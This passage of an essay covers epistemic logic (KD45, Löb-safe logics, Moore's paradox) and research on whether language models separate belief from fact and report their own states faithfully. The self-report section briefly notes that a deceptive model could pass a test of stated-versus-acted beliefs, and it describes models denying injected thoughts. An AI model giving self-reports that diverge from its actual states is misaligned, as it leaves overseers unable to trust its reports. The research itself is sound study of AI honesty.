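This argument does not use axiom 5. Dropping negative introspection, as Hintikka did, is therefore not enough to avoid the problem.

### Two Löb-safe logics

In the preprint *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach concludes that the standard logics are unsuitable for "reflective" agents, which can form beliefs about self-referential sentences. Besides KD45, Ahrenbach rejects S5, Hintikka's logic of knowledge and a combined system by Kraus and Lehmann. The logics of knowledge are unsuitable because of the truth axiom, Kp → p. Because it is a theorem, the agent knows it, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every p.

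Ahrenbach proposes two replacements. Both give up positive and negative introspection, for belief and for knowledge, and both keep axiom D. They also keep the principles that what an agent knows is true and that it believes what it knows. They differ in one further axiom:

- Reasonable Belief (Bp → ¬B¬Kp): an agent that believes p does not believe that it fails to know p.
- Supported Belief (Bp → ¬K¬Kp): an agent that believes p does not know that it fails to know p.

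Without axiom 4, the visitor could not take step 2 of her argument. Ahrenbach also leaves out axiom 5 because, together with Reasonable Belief, it would make axiom 4 derivable.

The systems with Supported Belief and Reasonable Belief have the same theorems, although the preprint describes the first as weaker. Suppose an agent with Supported Belief believed both p and that it does not know p. It would then believe "p, and I do not know p", a version of Moore's sentence. Nobody can know this sentence, since that would require both knowing p and not knowing it. This is provable in the agent's logic, so the agent knows that it does not know the sentence, and Supported Belief rules out believing it. So an agent that believes p never believes that it does not know p, which is Reasonable Belief.

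One could instead keep introspection and Löb's theorem and give up axiom D and the truth axiom. Provability logic does this, and researchers have used it to design programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. Ahrenbach prefers to keep both axioms, since without them knowledge could be false and a logic of belief would no longer set a standard for correct reasoning.

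### Does KD45 really fail?

KD45 itself is consistent because it has a model with one world. In that world the lamp is off, and the agent's only arrow leads from the world back to itself. All the axioms hold, and the agent believes no contradictions.

Löb's theorem fails in this model. Let p be "the lamp is on". The agent does not believe p, so Bp → p is vacuously true and the agent believes it. If Löb's theorem held, an agent that trusted itself on p in this way would also have to believe p.

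There is also no Löb sentence for p here. The agent considers only the actual world possible, so Bψ is true exactly when ψ is. A Löb sentence ψ would have to be equivalent to "if ψ, then p". If ψ were true, p would have to be true, but the lamp is off. If ψ were false, "if ψ, then p" would be true because its condition is false, so ψ would have to be true.

KD45 does not prove Löb's theorem unless its language includes added Löb sentences. Ahrenbach's counterexample to the theorem in the new logic needs only an arrow from w to v and one from v to itself, with p false at v. These arrows also satisfy KD45.

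The preprint has two replies to anyone who would leave such sentences out. One is that logicians already use self-referential formulas when they describe common knowledge. Writing Cp for "p is common knowledge", they accept that

Cp ↔ (p and everybody knows Cp).

This comparison is doubtful. In the formula for common knowledge, Cp occurs positively on the right-hand side, which means that making Cp true at more worlds never makes the right-hand side true at fewer. We can therefore find where Cp is true in any Kripke model by elimination. We start with all the worlds, remove those where p is false, and then keep removing any world with an arrow to a removed world. The equivalence holds when Cp is true at exactly the worlds that remain.

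In the Löb sentence, ψ occurs in the "if" part of Bψ → p, so making ψ true at more worlds can make Bψ → p true at fewer. In the one-world model, Bψ → p is false if ψ is true and true if ψ is false, so neither truth value works for ψ. Common knowledge is still well defined in that model, because Cp is true there exactly when p is. A logic can therefore include common knowledge without Löb sentences.

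The other, stronger reply is that people can understand a sentence such as "If I believe this sentence, then the lamp is on", so a logic for agents like us should be able to express it. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, argues for a similar view on the grounds that a reasoner needs to discuss changes to its own sentences, such as replacing "Mr. Smith" with "John". A language that can refer to its own sentences and describe such replacements can also form sentences that refer to themselves. Perlis shows that modal logics, including S5, then become inconsistent, as do logics that treat belief as a property of quoted sentences.

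However, his results also count against the Löb-safe logics. The results draw on a theorem by Richard Montague, which is related to the paradox of the Knower that *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, by Grim, attributes to Kaplan and Montague. Let σ be a sentence equivalent to "I do not know σ".

1. If I know σ, then σ is true, so I do not know σ. Therefore I do not know σ.
2. That is what σ amounts to, so σ is true.
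3. I have now proved σ, so I know it, which contradicts step 1.

This argument needs only the truth axiom and the rule that an agent knows whatever its logic proves, and both replacement systems keep these for knowledge. So if their agents can form sentences like σ, as Ahrenbach's case for expressiveness seems to require, both systems are inconsistent. A system is "Löb-safe" if the usual derivation of Löb's theorem fails in it or D does not apply, and neither condition prevents this paradox.

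Perlis also proves a result that supports giving up introspection. Suppose that whenever a consistent agent believes something, it believes that it does, and whenever it doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't. Let τ be a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe τ". If the agent believes τ, it believes both that it believes τ and that it doesn't, which contradicts its consistency. If it does not believe τ, it believes that it doesn't, so it infers τ and does believe it. No consistent agent can therefore have full introspection about such a sentence.

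### Trusting oneself on some things

Self-trust can still be reasonable in particular cases. Perlis's example is someone who believes, "If I believe I have an elder brother, then I have one." This seems sensible, since people are seldom wrong about such things. But under the conditions of Löb's theorem, an only child who believed it would come to believe in a brother who doesn't exist. Those conditions seem to be at fault here.

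Perlis proves that an agent can consistently have any number of such beliefs, as long as the sentences on which it trusts itself do not mention belief. But his construction guarantees introspection only for what the agent's original theory proves. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests another approach, for systems that estimate quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. Such an estimator would trust itself if it changed its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even before finding the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody yet has a clear enough account of these estimators to test the idea.

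An expressive agent cannot usefully give a blanket endorsement of its beliefs. If it meets the conditions of Löb's theorem, such an endorsement would lead it to believe every statement. An ordinary KD45 agent avoids this, but it endorses all its beliefs whether or not they are true. If it says, "I believe the lamp is on, and if I believe that, it is on", the second half gives a hearer no further evidence about the lamp.

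Smullyan makes the same point about formal systems. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so trusting a system because it proves this would be like trusting a man because he says he always tells the truth. A system that can't prove its own consistency isn't suspect for that reason either. Peano Arithmetic can't, but mathematicians can prove it consistent using methods that go beyond it.

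## Language models asked to tell belief from fact

For any sentence p, a KD45 agent believes that if it believes p, then p is true. A hearer has no reason to assume the same about other people's beliefs, since people are often wrong. Yet when a user says "I believe p" and p is false, many language models deny that the user believes it.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell belief from fact. It uses 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, such as history, mathematics and medicine. Half are facts taken from sources like Britannica and NASA, and half are versions of them made false by changing key details. The sentences appear in 13 tasks, making 13,000 questions. In verification tasks, the model must say whether a sentence is true. In confirmation tasks, it must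 say whether somebody believes the sentence, either the user ("I believe that p. Do I believe that p?") or a third person such as James or Mary. Other tasks concern nested knowledge, such as "James knows that Mary knows that p".

The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers 24 models. The table gives average results from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

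| Measure (%) | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true sentences | 84.8 | 91.1 |
| Accuracy in verifying false sentences | 71.5 | 91.5 |
| Drop in accuracy from true to false beliefs, first person | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Drop in accuracy from true to false beliefs, third person | 15.5 | 1.6 |

*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that newer models correctly confirmed 95% of false beliefs in the third person but only 62.6% in the first person. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on true first-person beliefs and 64.4% on false ones, while DeepSeek R1 scored over 90% on true ones and 14.4% on false ones.

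### What a correction gets wrong

James Zou, the study's senior author, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering "10%".

Let p be "humans use only 10% of their brains". As in the lamp model, p is false in the actual world, w, but true in v, the only world the user considers possible. In KaBLE's format, the user says "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe that p?" Bp is true at w, so the answer is "yes". A language model that instead checks whether p is true at w answers "no".

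The model would need the principle Bp → p to infer "the user does not believe p" from "p is false". This principle is the truth axiom, which holds for knowledge but not for belief. The model has treated the user's belief as if it were knowledge, since "no" is the right answer to "Do I know that p?" when p is false. A child who says that Sally will look in the box in the Sally-Anne test makes a similar mistake.

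A model that applied the truth axiom to everyone's beliefs would also fail when the believer is Mary. Newer models rarely fail in that case, so they can apparently handle false beliefs in some settings.

"Mary believes that p" presents Mary's belief as a fact, while "I believe that p" is the user's own statement, which could be a joke or a lie. So "undeterminable", one of the options, would be a defensible answer to the first-person question, but KaBLE accepts only "yes". This difference probably explains little of the gap, because when researchers later examined how models reasoned about first-person questions, only 2.1% of the responses treated the belief as too subjective to determine.

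### Results from 2026

That figure comes from *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, in which Nguyen and Salim (2026) ran the first-person confirmation task on ten models with downloadable weights. The table gives their August 2026 results for seven of these models, as percentages of correct answers to questions with "believe". In the last column, the prompt also told the model that its job was not fact-checking.

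| Model (year) | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (2026) | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B (2026) | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B (2026) | 94 | 33 | 96 |

The newest models do not score highest on this task, and a high score can depend on the exact wording of the question. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 94.2% of false beliefs when asked "Do I believe", but only 63.6% when asked "Do I really believe".

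Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as GPT or Claude. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* provides the nearest evidence, from a different test of belief tracking. On its strictest measure, which requires correct answers to every variant of a question, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and people scored 87.5. GPT-4, the best model in 2023, had scored 12.3. This large improvement does not show whether GPT-5.5 would confirm a user's own false belief.

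Nguyen and Salim also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was higher for true claims than for false ones by 28 percentage points with "believe", 49 with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". The last result is hard to interpret because "remember" usually implies truth, so a model could reasonably deny that the user remembers something that never happened.

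With "seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims than for false ones. This suggests that when a user said "I seriously doubt that p" and asked "Do I seriously doubt that p?", the models were answering something more like "Am I right to doubt that p?" If they had simply reported whether p is true, they would have answered "no" when p was false, and so done worse on false claims.

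### Correcting the user or failing to represent the belief

A model that answers "no" may have represented the user's belief correctly but prioritized correcting the user. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, calls this a "premature fact check". He would like a system to register the user's belief before checking the facts.

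The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In one case a user supposed that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, concluded that the statement was false, and answered "no". Nguyen and Salim had another language model classify 9,000 such responses, and found that the models had checked the facts in 42.9% of them. On false claims, the responses with a fact check were correct 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those without one.

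This correlation does not show that checking facts causes wrong answers, since the same features of a question could lead a model to do both. Nguyen and Salim therefore changed the instructions and kept the questions the same. The table gives average accuracy on false claims, in percent.

| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking permitted | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
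| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

They also intervened inside the models to reduce each model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in confirming false beliefs from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy in recognizing the same kind of claim as false fell only from 83% to 80%, so the change did not simply make it answer "yes" to everything. The intervention had little effect on the other nine models or made their results slightly worse.

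The effect of the instructions is good evidence that much of the failure comes from a tendency to correct the user. It is weaker evidence that models represent the user's belief, because the right answer in this task is always "yes". Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions in the list of options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for agreeing. A better design would vary what the user believes independently of what the question asks. The table shows how three kinds of model would answer.

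| The user believes that humans use | The question asks whether the user believes it is | Model that tracks the belief | Model that checks the facts | Model that always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 10% | Only 10% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only 10% | More than 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10% | More than 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10% | Only 10% | No | No | Yes |

Only the second row separates the first model from both of the others, and the KaBLE task contains only questions like those in the first and third rows. A model could still pass all four by comparing the wording of the statement and the question. The test should therefore also ask for something that follows from the belief, such as what the user would answer in a quiz about the brain, and give the model a separate place to state the facts. If the model then answers the belief questions correctly, its earlier failures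 came from a tendency to correct the user. If it still answers them wrongly, it probably failed to represent the belief.

Other evidence suggests that models can represent false beliefs, at least those of characters in stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) traces this ability to how a model routes information through a shared internal slot, and finds that beliefs about beliefs use the same slot as simple beliefs. It also cites a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 open-weight models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character knows.

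### Moore's paradox

KaBLE tests whether a model can separate a user's belief from the facts. The speaker of Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", separates the two. If p means "it is raining" and Bp means "I believe that p", the sentence is p ∧ ¬Bp.

The sentence can easily be true. Suppose it is raining at world w and dry at world v, and a woman in a windowless room considers both possible. At w, p ("it is raining") is true, but she does not believe it because she has not ruled out v, so the sentence is true of her at w.

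As the first section explained, she cannot believe it herself in KD45. She would have to believe both halves, so Bp and B¬Bp would both hold. By axiom 4, Bp implies BBp, and axiom D rules out believing both Bp and ¬Bp.

This proof doesn't use negative introspection. The principle Bp → ¬B¬Bp, which is weaker than axiom 4 and which Páez prefers to it, is enough by itself to rule out the two beliefs. According to Rieger's *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, the weakest logic that excludes such beliefs is K5c, which adds a single axiom to K, equivalent to this principle. Rieger argues that avoiding false beliefs is enough to justify K5c, so introspection matters less to the paradox than it first seems.

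Asserting the sentence is self-defeating because someone who asserts p presents herself as believing p, and the second half denies that she does. A sincere KD45 speaker can never say it. A credulous hearer who accepted it under van Ditmarsch's rule for announcements would keep only worlds where the speaker believes the whole sentence. No such worlds exist, so the hearer would believe everything.

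"It is raining, but you don't know it" is instead a self-refuting statement, like the one about the marble in the section on lying. A speaker can say it truthfully, but saying it makes it false, as Hintikka noticed in a passage that Holliday and Icard quote.

### Asserting the sentence and reading it aloud

Whether it is absurd to add "but I don't believe that" to a statement depends on what the speaker is doing. A pupil who reads "It is raining" aloud from a worksheet isn't presenting it as her own belief, so she can sensibly add those words.

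Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used this difference to test 12 language models in October 2026: 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. They took 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and turned each into three statements by a speaker called Robin:

- a Moorean sentence: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"
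- a coherent sentence: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay"
- a contradiction: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't"

Each model had to say whether Robin's statement made sense. Overall, the models accepted coherent sentences most often, then Moorean sentences, then contradictions, as people do. They generally accepted paraphrases such as "but I don't think it is" no more often than the original, so they were not just recognizing familiar wording.

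In the reading condition, a teacher asks each pupil to read the sentence on their worksheet aloud and add a comment. The sentence on Robin's worksheet is "The side gate is closed", and Robin says the same Moorean sentence as before. One control used the coherent sentence instead. In the other, Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", and "It's my turn" is not on the worksheet. The table shows how much the classroom setting raised acceptance, in percentage points.

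| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence, first half read aloud | 53 | 40 |
| Coherent sentence | 6 | 15 |
| Moorean sentence not on the worksheet | −4 | 10 |

Most of the increase therefore came from Robin reading, not from the classroom setting. The result is less clear without reasoning, because the controls rose too.

### The same model as speaker and listener

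A model could get these answers right by inferring what Robin must believe or by recalling what philosophers have written about such sentences. To distinguish the two, Zheng and colleagues checked whether each model's judgements as a listener agreed with its answers about what a speaker would do.

The test used 12 situations that differ in the facts, Robin's evidence, what she believes, and whether she is asserting, reading, teasing or misspeaking. For each situation, the model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each of four things: p, not p, "I don't know whether p" and the Moorean sentence. In separate prompts, it read one of these sentences and rated how likely Robin was to have been in each situation when she said it.

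The two sets of ratings should fit together. In the Rational Speech Act framework, a standard model of how listeners interpret speakers,

L(s | M) ∝ P(s) × S(M | s).

Here M is the Moorean sentence and s is a situation. S(M | s) is the probability that a speaker in s would say M, P(s) is the prior probability of s, and L(s | M) is the probability a listener assigns to s after hearing M. If a model assigns zero probability to Robin saying M in s, it should also assign zero probability to s once Robin has said M, however likely s was beforehand.

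Many models gave answers as speakers that did not match their answers as listeners. In one situation, Robin has checked that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe that it is false. Zheng and colleagues compare this to someone who has seen the safety inspections for a glass skywalk and still believes that it will give way. As speakers, most Qwen models and all the Gemma and Haiku models said that Robin would assert "The skywalk is not safe" and would not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". As listeners, the same models took the second sentence as a sign that she might be in this situation.

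Zheng and colleagues measured how often a model, as a listener, accepted a situation even though it had said the speaker would never utter the sentence there. Averaged by family, the rate was 2% to 34% without reasoning and 27% to 58% with it. The rate of the opposite error, rejecting a situation in which the speaker would say the sentence, was 0% to 25% without reasoning, and reasoning changed it by at most 11 percentage points. Only three models without reasoning, and one with it, were consistent in every situation.

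In the skywalk case, the answers the models give as speakers fit the definition of sincerity in KD45, because Robin does not believe that the skywalk is safe and so cannot sincerely say that it is. But some philosophers hold that a speaker may assert whatever her evidence justifies, which would allow Robin to say the Moorean sentence. The mismatch therefore shows that the two answers do not follow from a single view of what speakers may say, but it does not show which answer is wrong.

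Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. They also examined 1,741 chains of reasoning. When the sentence appeared without context, 70% of the chains rejected it by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. In the skywalk and reading cases, most chains accepted the sentence by reinterpreting it, for example by treating its first half as a report of what Robin's notes said. No chain started from Robin's evidence and beliefs and worked out what she could assert. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule in every chain but rejected the sentence in about half of them.

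This makes the conclusion plausible, but what a model writes while reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer. The comparison of speakers and listeners also has a weakness, because Zheng and colleagues treated a speaker's rating below a cut-off as "would never say this", when a small probability can still matter to a listener. If Robin is unlikely to say the Moorean sentence in any situation, a listener who hears it has to choose among unlikely explanations, and may reasonably consider one that fell below the cut-off. Putting the same questions to people would also help, as they may not be fully consistent as speakers and listeners either.

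## Language models reporting on themselves

Experimenters stipulate Robin's beliefs, so a description of them is easy to check. A model's statement about itself is harder to check, because when a model outputs "I believe this patient has heart disease", nobody can look up which possible worlds it has ruled out. Researchers instead compare such statements with something they can observe or control, such as the model's decisions, preferences they have trained into it, or activity they have added to its network. Decisions offer the weakest test because researchers can only record them, whereas they choose the trained preferences and can switch the added activity on and off.

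### Stated probabilities and decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In another, it read the same description and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. This second conversation did not include the stated probability, so the model could not adjust its decision to fit it.

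The question is whether an agent that really held the stated probabilities could have made those decisions. Yamin and colleagues don't assume that they know the model's goals, or that it always picks the best action. They consider any "near-rational" agent, which gives each action a value if the patient is ill and a value if the patient is healthy. If Vₐ(b) is the expected value of action a under belief b, the agent chooses each action with a probability qₐ so as to maximise

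Σₐ qₐVₐ(b) − C(q).

The term C(q) is a penalty that can make the agent spread its choices over several actions. For example, it can represent random variation or a reluctance to depart from a default policy.

The description of the patient affects this agent's choice only through b. So once we know b, knowing the action should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill, 30 of them are ill, and the model diagnoses the condition in 20. If it picked those 20 at random, about six should be ill. If 15 are ill, its decisions used information that the stated probability didn't reflect. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so calibration is not enough for fidelity.

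The second condition is that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, some near-rational agent with the stated beliefs would have produced the same data. This does not prove that the model holds those beliefs, and they note that a sophisticated deceiver could meet both conditions.

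The researchers used four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. To measure the gap, they predicted whether each patient was ill, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from the probability and the model's action together. If the stated probabilities included all the information the model used to decide, adding the action would not reduce the prediction error. The table gives the average reduction over the four tasks.

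| Model | Reduction in error (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.89 | 1.25 to 8.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.11 | −4.83 to 15.06 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.15 | −1.22 to 13.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.19 | 6.11 to 24.27 |

The averages combine very different results across tasks. Llama 4 Scout's gap was about 30% for diabetes, where the other models had almost none. For heart disease, all four models had gaps of about 10% or more. A more sensitive test found some leftover information in all 16 combinations of model and task, but often too little to improve predictions. Violations of the second condition were less common, and the only clear one was in Llama 4 Scout's decisions about fever.

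A gap does not show that a model is dishonest. It could come from rounding, since a model that reports both 27% and 33% as "30%" loses information. A model might also sincerely underestimate the risk for older patients and, separately, be more willing to diagnose them. Its decisions would then carry information that its stated probability lacked, and the test would count a preference as an unreported belief. Yamin and colleagues accept this because any decisions would be compatible with any beliefs if an agent's values could depend on the description of the patient.

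The models also broke a basic rule of probability. If a model gives one probability for patients who exercise and another for those who don't, the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is, should equal the probability it gives when it isn't told whether the patient exercises. The models' errors were generally much larger than those of a statistical program, and models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this test.

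### Reports about trained preferences

When a model's reports and decisions disagree, it would help to know what the model was supposed to have learned. To make sure they knew this, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For instance, Gregor Samsa chooses between washing machines that differ in five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers gave him a random weight for each attribute and trained the model to pick the machine with the higher weighted score. The training data never stated the weights, and the model could not guess them from common sense.

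They then inferred the weights behind the model's choices and, in separate conversations, asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The table shows correlations at two checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

| Checkpoint | Choices and intended weights | Choices and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1000 the model had largely learned the preferences but described them badly. By checkpoint 3000 it described them well, although nobody had trained it to do so. A hearer who had tested only the model's choices at checkpoint 1000 would not have known that its reports were unreliable.

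This delay does not occur in every model. Smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became faithful, and those of the 4B and 8B models tended to be the opposite of how they behaved. Gemma 4 31B gave faithful reports without the same delay. With step-by-step reasoning on, Qwen3-32B's reports stayed comparatively faithful throughout training. Perhaps it could work out its preferences by imagining choices, though Atkinson and colleagues tested this in only one run.

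A report can be faithful without being grounded. A model may correctly describe itself as a language model because its training data included that description, without examining anything inside itself. Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested whether the same parts of a model produced its choices and its reports:

1. They made 32 pairs of models. Both members of a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from checkpoint 1000 and the other from checkpoint 3000.
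2. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well (a correlation of at least 0.9), while the correlation between choices and reports was below 0.3 in one and above 0.9 in the other.
3. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to its choices and how much it contributed to its reports.
4. They measured the similarity of these two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

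The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. The method doesn't require anyone to read or understand the reports.

The two groups also differed in where they used the preferences. Layer 38 of 64 mattered most for reports in both groups. It also mattered most for choices in faithful models, but in unfaithful models layer 49 mattered most for choices. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the network that put it into words to use it. In support of this, Qwen3-14B gave much more faithful reports when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

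The groups' similarity scores overlap, so the test can distinguish the groups but cannot reliably classify a single model. Every faithful model in this comparison also started from the later checkpoint, so some of the difference between the groups may come from other changes between the checkpoints. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score could be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but do not come from the process they describe.

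### Asking a model for a number

Developers also ask models to rate their own states on a scale, for example in welfare assessments. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested such ratings in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every response, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They left these questions and answers out of the rest of the conversation.

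They compared the ratings with probes. A probe is a direction in a network's internal activity that separates two kinds of response, such as those a model writes when told to be happy and when told to be sad. Pushing the activity along a probe changed the tone of the model's responses as expected, which suggests that the probes measured something relevant.

Eight models and four states gave 32 cases. The table compares each rating with its probe, which was read either during the response or just after the rating question. The last column covers only the cases counted in the middle column.

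| When the researchers read the probe | Cases with a clear positive link | Variation in ratings explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 13 | 2.0 |
| After the question | 19 | 13.6 |

Asking the question shifted the probes' scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without it. A question about the length of the last response shifted them just as much. The question seems to change the state it asks about, much as some announcements change the truth of what they announce. The answer may then fit the new state rather than the one the hearer wanted to know about.

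Pushing the activity along a probe's direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of the 32 cases, so the ratings depend to some extent on the states the probes measure. But a rating was most closely linked to its own probe in only 9 cases, and a model's rating of itself was nearly as closely linked to its rating of the user. Larger models were no better at tracking the state before the question or at picking out the right state.

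The probes may measure the mood a response expresses, which need not be a separate internal state. When applied after the question, they measure the same activity that produces the rating, which could explain part of the stronger link.

### Does a model know more than an outsider could?

Even if a model's report matches and depends on an internal state, we may learn nothing from it that we couldn't work out from the model's text. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice in yourself without watching how you behave. If a model has no such access, a hearer could instead ask another model to read the same text.

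Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reported early evidence for privileged access. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of its output. They also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's answers, using the same number of examples. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own answers more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17%, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model. Before this training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they did poorly on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story.

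Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, pointed out that a model could predict its own behaviour best without any special access to it, because every model is most similar to itself. They tested 21 open models, including copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For pairs of sentences, they recorded which sentence each model gave a higher probability and which it chose when asked about grammar. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than expected from similarity alone. These models weren't trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues' findings about models that were.

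A second dispute was about what should count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it correctly describes an internal state that helped cause the report. The paper's example was a model that writes a sentence and then infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words.

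In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) replied with the case of a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer and correctly says that she has a fever. Her temperature caused the report, but she learned her temperature in a way that anyone else could. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

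They also repeated the temperature experiment with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their guesses were no better than chance, and models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did.

### Putting a concept into the network

An experimenter can rule out that a model is inferring its reports about itself from text by changing its internal activity without changing its input. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey obtained a pattern for a concept such as "ocean" by recording a model's activity after a request to talk about that word and subtracting its average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject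 thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials Lindsey added the pattern to one layer of the network, and in others added nothing.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
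- Internality: the state does not influence the description through the model's own output. A model that notices it keeps mentioning the sea, and infers that it is thinking about oceans, fails this criterion.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before or while it reports it. An urge to say "ocean" is not enough.

Lindsey's accuracy criterion concerns the model's internal state, so for a statement of belief it would require fidelity, whether or not the belief is true. The fourth criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. A tendency to say "ocean" could lead a model to complete the sentence "I am thinking about…" with that word, but would not by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought.

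With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected an injected concept and then correctly named it in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with no injection, the released models never claimed to detect one. Injecting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". But some variants trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect injections that had not happened, and so did models that had not yet gone through the later stages of training.

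These rates make a "yes" from Opus 4.1 much more informative than a "no". Suppose researchers inject a concept in half the trials, and a model says "yes" in 20% of the injection trials and never in the others. A hearer can be sure of an injection after a "yes", but a "no" lowers its probability only from 50% to 44%.

Some denials were plainly wrong. After an injection of "ocean", the concept shaped the model's answer even as the model denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

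In another experiment, Lindsey placed the word "bread" in the model's previous answer, where it made no sense. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected "bread" into the model's activity before that answer, the model accepted the word as its own choice. It apparently relied on its earlier activity to judge what it had intended, and Lindsey had falsified that activity. The model was in much the same position as a Byzantine agent with a fake entry in its log.

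### Detecting that something is there

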